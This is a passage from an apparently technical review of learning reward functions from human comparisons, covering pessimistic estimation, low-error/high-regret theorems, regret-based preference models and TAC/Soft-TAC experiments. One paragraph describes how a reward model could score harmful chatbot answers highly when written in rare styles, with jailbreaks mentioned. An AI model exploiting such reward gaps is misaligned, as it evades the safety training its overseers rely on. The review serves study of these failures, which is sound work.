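Actions a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the N − 1 comparisons between them give information only about the second weight, and just one comparison gives information about the first. In that comparison, a₃ is better than a₂ by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model the judge still picks a₂ 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted first weight is positive and the agent chooses a₁ or a₂, the two worst actions, with a regret of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average regret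 is at least 0.1 for every N above 1, so collecting more data in the same proportions never brings it below 0.1.

The error bound still holds because an error in the first weight adds little to the bound's left-hand side. With N = 10,000 and B = 2, an unlucky answer makes the fitted first weight about 1.36 instead of −1. That error of 2.36 adds only 2.36/√10,000, or about 0.024.

Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate, which works in four steps.

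1. Fit the weights by maximum likelihood as usual.
2. Take the set of all weight vectors that lie within the error bound of the fitted ones.
3. Score each policy by the lowest return that any weights in the set give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The lowest return has a simple formula:

score = ŵ·z − f √[zᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹z], where z = φ(π) − v.

Here φ(π) is the policy's average feature list, and f is the right-hand side of the error bound. The square root is large when the data contain little information about z. The reference list v is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between options. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data as v.

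The next table uses a₃ as the reference, with N = 10,000 and the unlucky answer. It sets f to 0.04, about two standard errors of the second weight, and assumes the fitted value of that weight is correct.

| Action | First two features | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
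| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The agent now picks a₄, the best action. With more data, f shrinks, but the square root for a₁ and a₂ grows at the same rate. Their penalty therefore stays near 4, while the penalty on a₄ goes to zero. In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's regret shrank towards zero, but the ordinary policy's did not.

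In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times f √[z*ᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹z*], where z* is the value of z for the best policy. The data need to cover only the best policy well, because the penalty rules out behaviour that they don't cover. The same inequality holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic policy is nearly as good as any policy they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

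Pessimism would keep the delivery robot off the flower beds even if nobody minded it crossing them, because the penalty for crossing grows without limit as λ goes to zero. To get the guarantee, the agent gives up useful behaviour that the comparisons don't cover.

For sequences of actions, the method's proof assumes that the designer knows how actions change the state. For rewards that aren't linear in the weights, the error bound contains a term that doesn't vanish with more data. The exact calculation isn't feasible for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy near behaviour that the data cover.

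### Low error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask what a low error can guarantee when the learned reward may take any form, including a neural network. Let D(s, a) be the share of the training data with state s and action a. The error of a learned reward is its average distance from the true reward over D, divided by the range of the true reward. They rescale regret so that the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

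They define a data distribution as safe, for an error ε and a regret limit ℓ, if every learned reward with error up to ε leads only to policies with regret below ℓ. If the data include every combination of state and action, some ε is small enough to make them safe. Lukas Fluri, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J)/(range of R) × (smallest D(s, a)) × ℓ.

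R is the true reward, J is a policy's expected return under R, and γ is the discount factor. The range of J is at most the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so the error ε must be below 0.71 × (smallest D) × ℓ, where D is the share of the data that each combination of state and action receives and ℓ is the limit on regret. With a million combinations, the smallest share is at most one in a million, so keeping regret below 0.1 requires an error below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so it can't be loosened by more than that.

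If the designer fixes ε first, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least ℓ and the state–action pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data.

The proof constructs a misleading reward by taking the true reward and raising it to its maximum on every pair that the bad policy visits. The average error stays below ε because the altered pairs are rare and no value changes by more than the true reward's range. But the bad policy now earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward.

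In some environments, no data distribution is safe. Suppose ε is 0.01 and 100 bad policies visit entirely different pairs. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less, and the construction can use that policy.

The summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will hardly appear in the training data, so a reward model can give harmful answers in one of them a high score with almost no increase in its average error.

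Penalising departures from a reference policy helps only partly. Training then maximises the learned return minus η times a measure of the departure. If the data cover every state-action pair and the error is small enough, the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already optimal for the penalised objective under the true reward. But for a fixed error ε, a misleading reward can still lead to a high-regret policy if the state-action pairs visited by the worst policy make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data. The constant C depends on the environment, the penalty and the regret limit. These pairs must be rarer than they would need to be without the penalty, because their false reward must be high enough to outweigh it.

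With the KL penalty common in language-model training, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/η), where η is the weight of the penalty. An answer's probability rises from one in a million to 90% if its learned reward exceeds every other answer's by 16η. If the reference policy also generated the training data, 100,000 comparisons would probably never include that answer. Fluri and colleagues prove that this setup is unsafe whenever each prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

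### The worst case and ordinary training

These theorems show that a good score on the training distribution can't rule out a bad policy, but not how often one results. Fluri and colleagues define a data distribution as unsafe if there is even one misleading reward function, including one that no training run would ever learn. In a summary, Fluri acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and describes the results as only weak evidence that current alignment methods are too immature for high-stakes use. Fluri also suggests that the results may help explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, but the paper doesn't test this.

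The construction also requires a reward function that can change for a few rare behaviours without changing for any others. A reward with five weights usually can't do this, because changing a weight changes the return of every behaviour that involves its feature. It can if a feature appears only in rare behaviour, as the flower beds do. With a linear reward, the designer can look for such features directly. The designer could also have found the poorly measured weight in the four-action example by computing its standard error.

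Experiments with learned rewards suggest that poor coverage matters in ordinary training. Usually, an agent trains on a learned reward while people compare its latest behaviour and the reward is updated to match their judgments. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) froze the final reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and generated the judgments from the true reward with Bradley–Terry noise.

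McKinney and colleagues varied how long they trained the original agent, from one million to eight million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. With longer training, the original agent earned higher true returns, but new agents trained on the learned reward earned lower ones. The researchers suspect this is because the longer-trained agent produced mostly good behaviour to compare. A new agent starts out behaving badly, and the reward was fitted to few comparisons showing which of two bad attempts was better.

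In a simpler environment, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agent seldom entered the other room, and the neural network sometimes wrongly assigned that room high rewards. New agents trained on its rewards performed inconsistently, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced these errors, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. Both environments are simple, and longer training did not significantly worsen the problem in the room environment, so the HalfCheetah result may not generalize.

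### Summed reward or regret

A fit can also go wrong because people don't judge clips the way the preference loss assumes. The standard model compares the summed rewards of two clips. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped, so it loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

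They propose that people instead compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this the clip's regret, by analogy with the regret of a policy. Let V(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. In an environment without randomness,

regret of a clip = V(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V(last state)].

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, so V is −5. Two steps towards the goal give a total reward of −2 and leave the agent at V = −3, for a regret of 0. Two steps away also give −2 but leave it at V = −7, for a regret of 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people will split evenly between these clips, while the regret model predicts that they will nearly always choose the one that moves towards the goal.

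When outcomes are random, the regret model scores each decision by its expected result, not its actual one. Not buying a lottery ticket therefore scores better than buying one that happens to win. People can judge decisions by either result, so the regret model isn't obviously right in such cases.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 judgments from 50 people recruited online. The task was to drive a van across a grid to a destination worth 50. Hitting a sheep lost 50 and ended the trip. Participants first learned the rewards as amounts of money, so the researchers could calculate what each model predicted. The average preference loss was 0.62 for summed reward, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 54%, 57% and 50% for the actual answer. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual judgments well.

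A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (a correlation of at least 0.3), which summed reward alone can't explain.

With about 18 to 90 judgments, the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The comparison gave the summed-reward model an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of judgments solely to improve its results. Without that batch, its policies did worse than random behaviour.

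Knox and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited preferences generated by the model being fitted, the regret model identifies the set of optimal policies but the summed-reward model sometimes doesn't. One reason is that comparing clips of equal length can't determine the fixed reward per step. Values of −1 and +1 then fit equally well, but with +1 the agent earns the most reward by never reaching the goal.

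Fitting the regret model is harder because V depends on the weights being fitted. Knox and colleagues first calculate the expected feature totals of a set of policies from each state. For any weights w, they then approximate V by the return of the best of these policies under w. The loss is then no longer guaranteed to have a single minimum.

### Fitting the wrong model of people

If people judge by regret but the fit assumes they judge by summed reward, the result can still be good. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that a sufficiently flexible fit learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each action's regret. This equals the true reward plus a potential-based shaping term, with the optimal value function V as the potential, so the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and the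 optimal policy stays the same. In the paper's experiments, Q-learning learned faster with the fitted advantage than with the true reward.

The estimates contain errors and an arbitrary constant, so the best action in a state may score slightly above or below 0. If some loop of states has a positive total, an agent that doesn't discount can repeat it forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it should carry on. One experiment compared training on the estimates as a reward with choosing the action that has the highest estimate. The two methods gave different returns in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including zero-reward steps after the end of an episode in the comparisons reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

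In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, by contrast, a similar mismatch produced the worst possible policy because the fitted reward depends only on the state. The agent therefore gets credit for every step it spends in a valuable state. The advantage also depends on the action, so it can penalize the agent for staying put when it should move on. A linear reward with a few features may be unable to represent either function exactly. In that case, people's expectations about the future affect the weights of any features that correlate with good prospects, such as closeness to the goal.

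Both the regret model and the optimal-advantage result assume that the judge knows what the best behaviour would achieve. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) drops that assumption and replaces V with the judge's beliefs about future reward. Someone comparing two unfinished chess games, for example, may be wrong about who is winning. The method fits the reward and the beliefs together and can, in theory, recover the reward even if the beliefs are mistaken.

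Researchers can also try to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), participants who saw each clip's summed reward or regret gave judgments closer to the corresponding preference model. Those judgments also led to nearly optimal policies more often, except that with the largest training sets the summed-reward group only matched the control group. This method can't be used in practice, because calculating either number requires the true reward.

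Training people to apply one of the models also changed their judgments, but its effect on the learned reward was mixed. Regret training produced better rewards than no training, while summed-reward training produced comparatively poor ones. When participants moved to a new task after training, only the summed-reward group still followed its model more closely than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret while learning a new task was too tiring. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models and settings.

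A designer can sometimes avoid choosing between the summed-reward and regret models. The two give identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no randomness. Whole trajectories take longer to watch than clips, but if the reward is linear, the designer can show people each trajectory's feature totals instead.

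## Hand-tuned and fitted weights compared

The most direct way to test a set of weights is to train a policy with them, which can take days. A faster check uses trajectories that people have already compared. The designer computes each trajectory's return under the weights and counts how often the trajectory people preferred has the higher return. Researchers have given practitioners this count as a guide for tuning by hand, and have also turned it into a loss function for fitting weights.

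### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, defined the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) as a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs that the reward function orders as people do, and Q is the number it orders the other way. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in people's judgments. Without ties, TAC is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, so random guessing scores about 0.

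Suppose people rank careful work by the delivery robot first, fast work second and standing still last. If the reward for a delivery is fixed at 1, the penalty for a bump determines the TAC.

| Penalty | Order under the reward | Pairs in agreement | TAC | Regret if the true penalty is 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Careful, fast, stationary | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Careful, stationary, fast | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
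| 0.9 | Fast, careful, stationary | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 8 | Stationary, careful, fast | 1 of 3 | −0.33 | 5.3 |

Penalties of 3 and 0.9 have the same TAC, but a penalty of 3 is harmless because careful work still ranks first. TAC counts every pair equally, while the best policy depends only on what ranks highest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used TAC to score their fitted weights because training policies took too much compute. They see counting every pair equally as an advantage, because they wanted to know how a reward function ranks all trajectories, including poor ones. How it ranks poor trajectories can matter too, because an agent early in training has mostly poor behaviour to choose from.

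Multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves TAC unchanged. So does adding a potential-based term, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Equivalent reward functions therefore get equal scores, but a designer can't use TAC to tell whether the rewards are too large or too small for the learning algorithm.

Several metrics published between 2021 and 2024 measure how far a reward function is from the true one, which designers rarely have. Other earlier checks give only a pass or a fail.

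A TAC score also depends on the trajectories used to compute it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including clearly different kinds of behaviour, for example from partly trained agents. They scored 54 reward functions in Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid from the experiments of Booth and colleagues, using random sets of trajectories, and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. The preferences came from the task metric, so this test doesn't show how many judgments would be needed from people who judge inconsistently.

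TAC saves the most time when there are many candidate reward functions. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, computed it for each new batch of reward functions for a racing game and trained agents only on the highest-scoring ones. Fully training a production-level agent for that game takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

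### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues also tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, along with a ranking of 12 trajectories that supposedly came from a domain expert. For each pair, they chose the function that better matched the ranking. Each practitioner did this under three conditions.

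| Information given | Better function chosen | Average time (seconds) | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 661 | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 93% | 334 | 1.96 |
| With TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 393 | 1.83 |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which someone has to do before TAC can be used.

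The choice between reward functions was easy for anyone who trusted the TAC score. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function avoided hunger for fewer than two of the 200 steps on average, compared with 30 to 52 steps for the better one. The study used the same task metric to produce the "expert" ranking and to judge which function was better. The results therefore show that TAC helps when the preferences behind it are correct, but not how it performs when the expert makes mistakes.

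### A metric that ranks policies

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate good reward functions from mediocre ones. Its alternative, PPAC, is a four-step method that assumes one expert policy produced all the preferred trajectories and one worse policy produced all the rejected ones.

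1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift this policy repeatedly towards actions with higher estimated value, and keep a series of the resulting policies. With exact estimates, each policy is better than the one before.
4. Run all the policies, rank them by their returns under the candidate reward function, and compute the correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced them.

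Five reward functions of decreasing quality were tested on a grid task with a key and a door, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, grid | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward plus a potential-based term | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
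| Constant (grid) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the cases that TAC scores equally, but the data put TAC at a disadvantage. Every pair compared a fully trained policy with a half-trained one, so any reward function that ranks those two policies correctly will score close to 1, and the pairs were not chosen to test the unrelated goal. The random reward's score of −1.00 points to the same problem. A random reward should score near 0 on varied pairs, but here it can get every pair wrong just by ranking the two policies wrongly. TAC might have detected the bonuses if the pairs had covered more kinds of behaviour.

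PPAC also requires running new policies, in a simulator or in the real system, while TAC needs only recordings. Wang and colleagues add that PPAC is unreliable if the estimates of the expert's values are poor, and that a high score is meaningful only for situations the trajectories cover.

### Eleven practitioners and a lunar lander

Setting reward weights from scratch is harder than choosing between two finished reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani and a team mostly from Sony AI asked 11 practitioners to set the weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. The reward has eight features: changes in distance from the pad, in speed, in tilt and in leg contact; use of the main engine and of the side engines; crashing; and landing safely.

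One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. All could see the return of each clip under their current weights, and six also saw the TAC. The team then trained five agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

| Group | Final TAC | Landing success | Adjustments |
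|---|---|---|---|
| Without TAC | 0.68 | 0 | 8 |
| Without TAC | 0.61 | 0 | 21 |
| Without TAC | 0.24 | 0 | 79 |
| Without TAC | 0.41 | 0 | 54 |
| Without TAC | 0.64 | 0.99 | 86 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 1.00 | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0 | 16 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 0.17 | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 1.00 | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.81 | 0.99 | 89 |

Landing success averaged 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it. The group with TAC made only slightly fewer adjustments on average (44 against 50) but reported a lower workload (2.81 against 4.07 on a seven-point scale).

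The average of 0.20 comes entirely from one person. The reported p-value of 0.042 is from a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit from TAC, and the two-sided equivalent is about 0.08. If one more person without TAC had done as well as the successful one, even the one-sided value would have risen to about 0.13. The study is therefore modest evidence that TAC helps, and it isn't enough to determine by how much.

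Three of the five people whose agents never landed on the pad had given a weight the wrong sign. Two of them rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third rewarded it for crashing.

Two other participants chose nearly identical weights, with −1 for distance, 1 for leg contact, −10 for a crash and 10 for a safe landing. One of them also subtracted 0.1 for every step of engine use and penalised tilt ten times as heavily as the other did. That reward had the higher TAC, 0.68 against 0.62, but agents trained on it never landed on the pad, while agents trained on the other always did. The engine penalty is a plausible cause, because 100 steps with one engine firing cancel the reward for landing.

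One person in the TAC group rewarded only safe landings and set every other weight to zero. The resulting reward function had a respectable TAC of 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time, probably because it had no other terms to guide their learning. TAC measures how a reward function ranks finished trajectories, which doesn't show whether an agent can learn from it.

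### Soft-TAC and mislabelled pairs

The same team then fitted weights by maximising TAC directly. Gradient methods can't use TAC itself, because it stays constant as the weights change and then jumps when a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC loss = 1 − average of tanh(αm).

Here m is the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other one, and α sets the steepness. Since tanh rises from −1 to 1, the average approaches TAC as α grows, if there are no ties.

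With α = ½, the Soft-TAC loss for one pair is twice the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the answer the judge rejected. The Soft-TAC loss for a pair never exceeds 2, whereas the preference loss grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident.

The gradients differ accordingly. The table gives the absolute slope of each loss with respect to m, with α = 1 as in the experiments.

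| Lead of the preferred trajectory (m) | Preference loss | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The pairs that the model gets most wrong have the largest effect on the weights under the preference loss and almost none under Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC therefore helps if those pairs are mislabelled. But if the labels are right and the starting weights are wrong, its fit can get stuck, because its loss isn't convex.

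*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* illustrates the difference with five items whose single feature has the values 0 to 4. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher of two neighbouring items, and one wrongly favours item 2 over item 4. After 40 passes through the data, Soft-TAC had raised the weight to about 2.3, while the preference loss had barely raised it. The preference loss has its minimum at a weight of about 0.53, which ranks the five items exactly as 2.3 does, so the mislabelled pair reduced only the model's confidence. Soft-TAC has no minimum here, and its weight would have kept growing with more training.

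Ignoring contrary answers can also leave the ratio between the weights undetermined. From the delivery robot's original twenty judgments, the preference loss set the penalty for a bump at about 1.7 deliveries. On the same judgments, the Soft-TAC loss approaches its lower limit of 0.4 as both weights grow, for any ratio of bump penalty to delivery reward between 1 and 7. It treats the four minority answers as errors, although they contain the information needed to determine the ratio.

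### How much label noise matters

Soft-TAC's resistance to noise has a short proof. The losses for the two possible answers to a pair always add up to 2. If the loss for the correct answer is ℓ and a share η of the labels are wrong, the expected loss is

(1 − η)ℓ + η(2 − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + 2η.

If η is below one half and the same for all pairs, the weights that minimise this also minimise the loss on clean labels. If η varies between pairs, the team's proof also requires that α grow without limit and that some reward function rank every clean pair correctly. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a similar result for noise that flips one of the two labels more often than the other.

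Another approach keeps the preference loss and corrects it. If a known share ε of the labels are wrong, the corrected loss for a pair is

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded answer − ε × loss for the opposite answer] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over the label errors, equals the loss on clean labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the correction for language models and puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. The corrected loss remains convex for a linear reward, but the designer has to know the error rate ε.

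Some data sets are much noisier than that. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human judgments contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons in two data sets of a robot hand manipulating a pen. Random mistakes alone shouldn't push the rate above 50%, so the judges may have cared about something the true reward leaves out. Soft-TAC's guarantee doesn't cover this case, since it requires most labels to be right.

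Noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model does less damage, because the preference loss already accounts for it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), such noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The results still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely, and in theory the trend appears only after more comparisons.

One experiment suggests that the choice of loss often makes little difference. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) found that the preference loss and mean absolute error performed similarly on four robot tasks, using labels from a model that judged pairs of images. Mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the label, so it equals Soft-TAC with α = ½ up to a constant factor. The labelling model tended to choose the second image when it was wrong,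 and the paper suggests this bias as a possible reason for the similar results.

### Weights fitted to 148 judgments

For Lunar Lander, Muslimani's team fitted all eight weights to the expert's 148 judgments. They repeated the fit ten times with each loss and trained an agent on each resulting set of weights.

| Source of the weights | Average landing success | TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners without TAC | 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.68 |
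| Practitioners with TAC | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.81 |
| Preference loss | 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Soft-TAC | 0.70 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Default reward | 1.00 | 0.62 |

The difference between 0.50 and 0.70 was not significant (p = 0.29 after correction). A rough 95% interval for Soft-TAC's advantage runs from −0.2 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a small disadvantage. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 reliably would take about 85 fits per loss. The extra fits would only average out the randomness in fitting and training, because every fit used the same judgments from one person.

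Soft-TAC did significantly better than the practitioners without TAC and about as well as those with it. Soft-TAC had an advantage, since its weights were fitted to all 148 judgments and the practitioners saw only 15.

With the preference loss, about half of the ten fits produced agents that always landed on the pad and the rest produced agents that never did, even though the ten rewards had nearly equal TACs. No other pattern would give the mean of 0.50 and standard error of 0.167.

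The fitted weights also varied more than they should have. If 148 judgments determine all eight weights, fits run to convergence with the preference loss would all reach the same minimum. In the ten fits, the weight on a safe landing was 2 to 13 times as large as the weight on distance. Each fit started from random weights and stopped when TAC and either accuracy or the loss no longer improved. The results are therefore not strict maximum-likelihood estimates, and the experiment is more a comparison of two complete fitting procedures than of two losses.

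The default reward had a lower TAC than all 20 fitted rewards, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time. This may be partly because the expert judged more than landing. For instance, the expert preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one, because a quick crash saved fuel. The default weights may also be easier to learn from. Whatever the reason, a designer who chose among these rewards by TAC would have rejected the best one.

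The team also fitted neural-network rewards for two simulated robots, using ratings from seven people for the arm Reacher and six for the one-legged Hopper. In Reacher, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with the preference loss, and Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people (p = 0.055). In Hopper, the returns were 1,011 and 991, and each loss did better for three people. The difference between the losses was much smaller than their gap to the true reward, which produced returns of −3.5 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper. Each person's thousands of pairs came from only 113 to 159 ratings, so they contain far less independent information than the same number of separate comparisons would.

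### One weight in Gran Turismo 7

The clearest difference between the losses appeared in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. To learn a reward for fast driving, the team recorded 56 drives by the game's built-in drivers and compared them by lap time, which gave 1,429 pairs. They fitted only the weight on progress along the track and left every other weight at its hand-set value. They repeated the fit six times with each loss and tested the trained agents in all 552 of the game's cars.

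| Source of the weight | Progress weight | Lap time (seconds) | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Preference loss | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

Every Soft-TAC agent had a faster average lap than every agent from the other two groups. On a second track with more corners, the same fitted rewards gave lap times of 135.9 seconds for Soft-TAC and 137.4 for the preference loss, compared with 136.3 for the default.

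Scale mattered here because the other weights stayed fixed. Soft-TAC gave progress 14 times as much weight relative to them as the preference loss did. The larger reward also made the learning algorithm's entropy bonus relatively weaker, because the bonus had a fixed coefficient of 0.01. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

TAC barely reflected the difference. It was 0.965 with the preference loss and 0.97 with Soft-TAC, so the rewards misranked roughly 25 and 21 of the 1,429 pairs, respectively.

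### Aggressive and timid driving

For driving style, experts watched 79 races and ranked small groups of them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. The team fitted two weights, a reward for overtaking and a penalty for collisions. In the test races, the agent started last, behind 19 opponents. Finishing positions are numbered from 0 (first) to 19 (last).

| Style and source | Overtaking reward | Collision penalty | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track | Final place |
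|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 16.0 |
| Aggressive, preference loss | 1.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | near 0 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 16.6 |
| Timid, default | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 17.0 |
| Timid, preference loss | 0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 17.5 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 |

Both losses moved the weights in the expected directions, and Soft-TAC moved them further. The aggressive agents from Soft-TAC left the track significantly more often than those from the preference loss, but the differences in collisions and overtaking attempts were not significant. For timid driving, no difference between the losses was significant after correction, although all four were in the direction of more timid driving with Soft-TAC.

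Some of the contrast between styles comes from how the team selected policies. They saved many versions of each agent during training and reported the ones that best matched the intended style. Agents trained on the same default reward had 9.3 collisions when the team selected for aggression and 4.4 when it selected for timidity. Collisions with Soft-TAC ranged from 24.1 to 1.0, a much wider gap than selection alone produced with the default reward.

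The timid rewards had negative TACs, about −0.27 with Soft-TAC and −0.32 with the preference loss, so they ranked most pairs in the wrong order. The fixed weights probably explain this, since the progress weight stayed at 1.0 and timid drivers tend to make slower progress. The team also restricted the fitted weights to between 0 and 15, so the fit couldn't penalise overtaking. The policies still became more timid, because a heavier collision penalty gives an agent more to gain by avoiding contact, even if the reward ranks whole races badly.

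### The loss, the data or the single free weight

A few badly misranked pairs can keep a fitted weight small. Suppose a reward with one weight ranks 98 pairs correctly and two incorrectly, and the feature differs by 1 in every pair. Minimizing the preference loss then gives a weight of 3.9. If the feature differs by 20 in the two misranked pairs, the weight falls to 0.37, although the reward ranks every pair as before. The team found the same mechanism in the fast-driving data, where large gradients from the misranked pairs cancelled those from the others.

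This sensitivity is a weakness of the standard preference loss, but maximum likelihood doesn't require it. Christiano and colleagues used a model that assumes a 10% chance of a random answer, which also limits the influence of any single pair. The team didn't test this model, so the experiment can't show that Soft-TAC is better than a preference loss that allows for errors.

Mislabelling can't explain the misranked pairs in the fast-driving data, because the labels came directly from lap times. In those pairs, the faster drive had the lower return, so the features did not capture what made it faster. Soft-TAC disregards such pairs, which is reasonable if they are accidents of a few drives but hides the problem if they result from a missing feature.

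Fitting one weight by itself probably mattered most. The order of the drives barely depended on the progress weight, so the comparisons contained little information about its size. With the preference loss, the size depended on how badly the misranked pairs contradicted the reward. The six Soft-TAC fits ended at weights from 3.9 to 8.2 with the same TAC, so the stopping point may have had as much influence as the data. Training then combined the fitted weight with hand-set weights that did not depend on the judgments.

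Lap times fell as the progress weight rose from 0.5 to 1 to 7, so a heavier progress weight may produce faster driving whether it is fitted or set by hand. Training agents with several hand-set weights between 1 and 15 would test this. If a hand-set weight of 7 led to the same lap times, Soft-TAC's advantage would be that its fitted weight happened to be larger.

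## Setting the numbers in reward code written by language models

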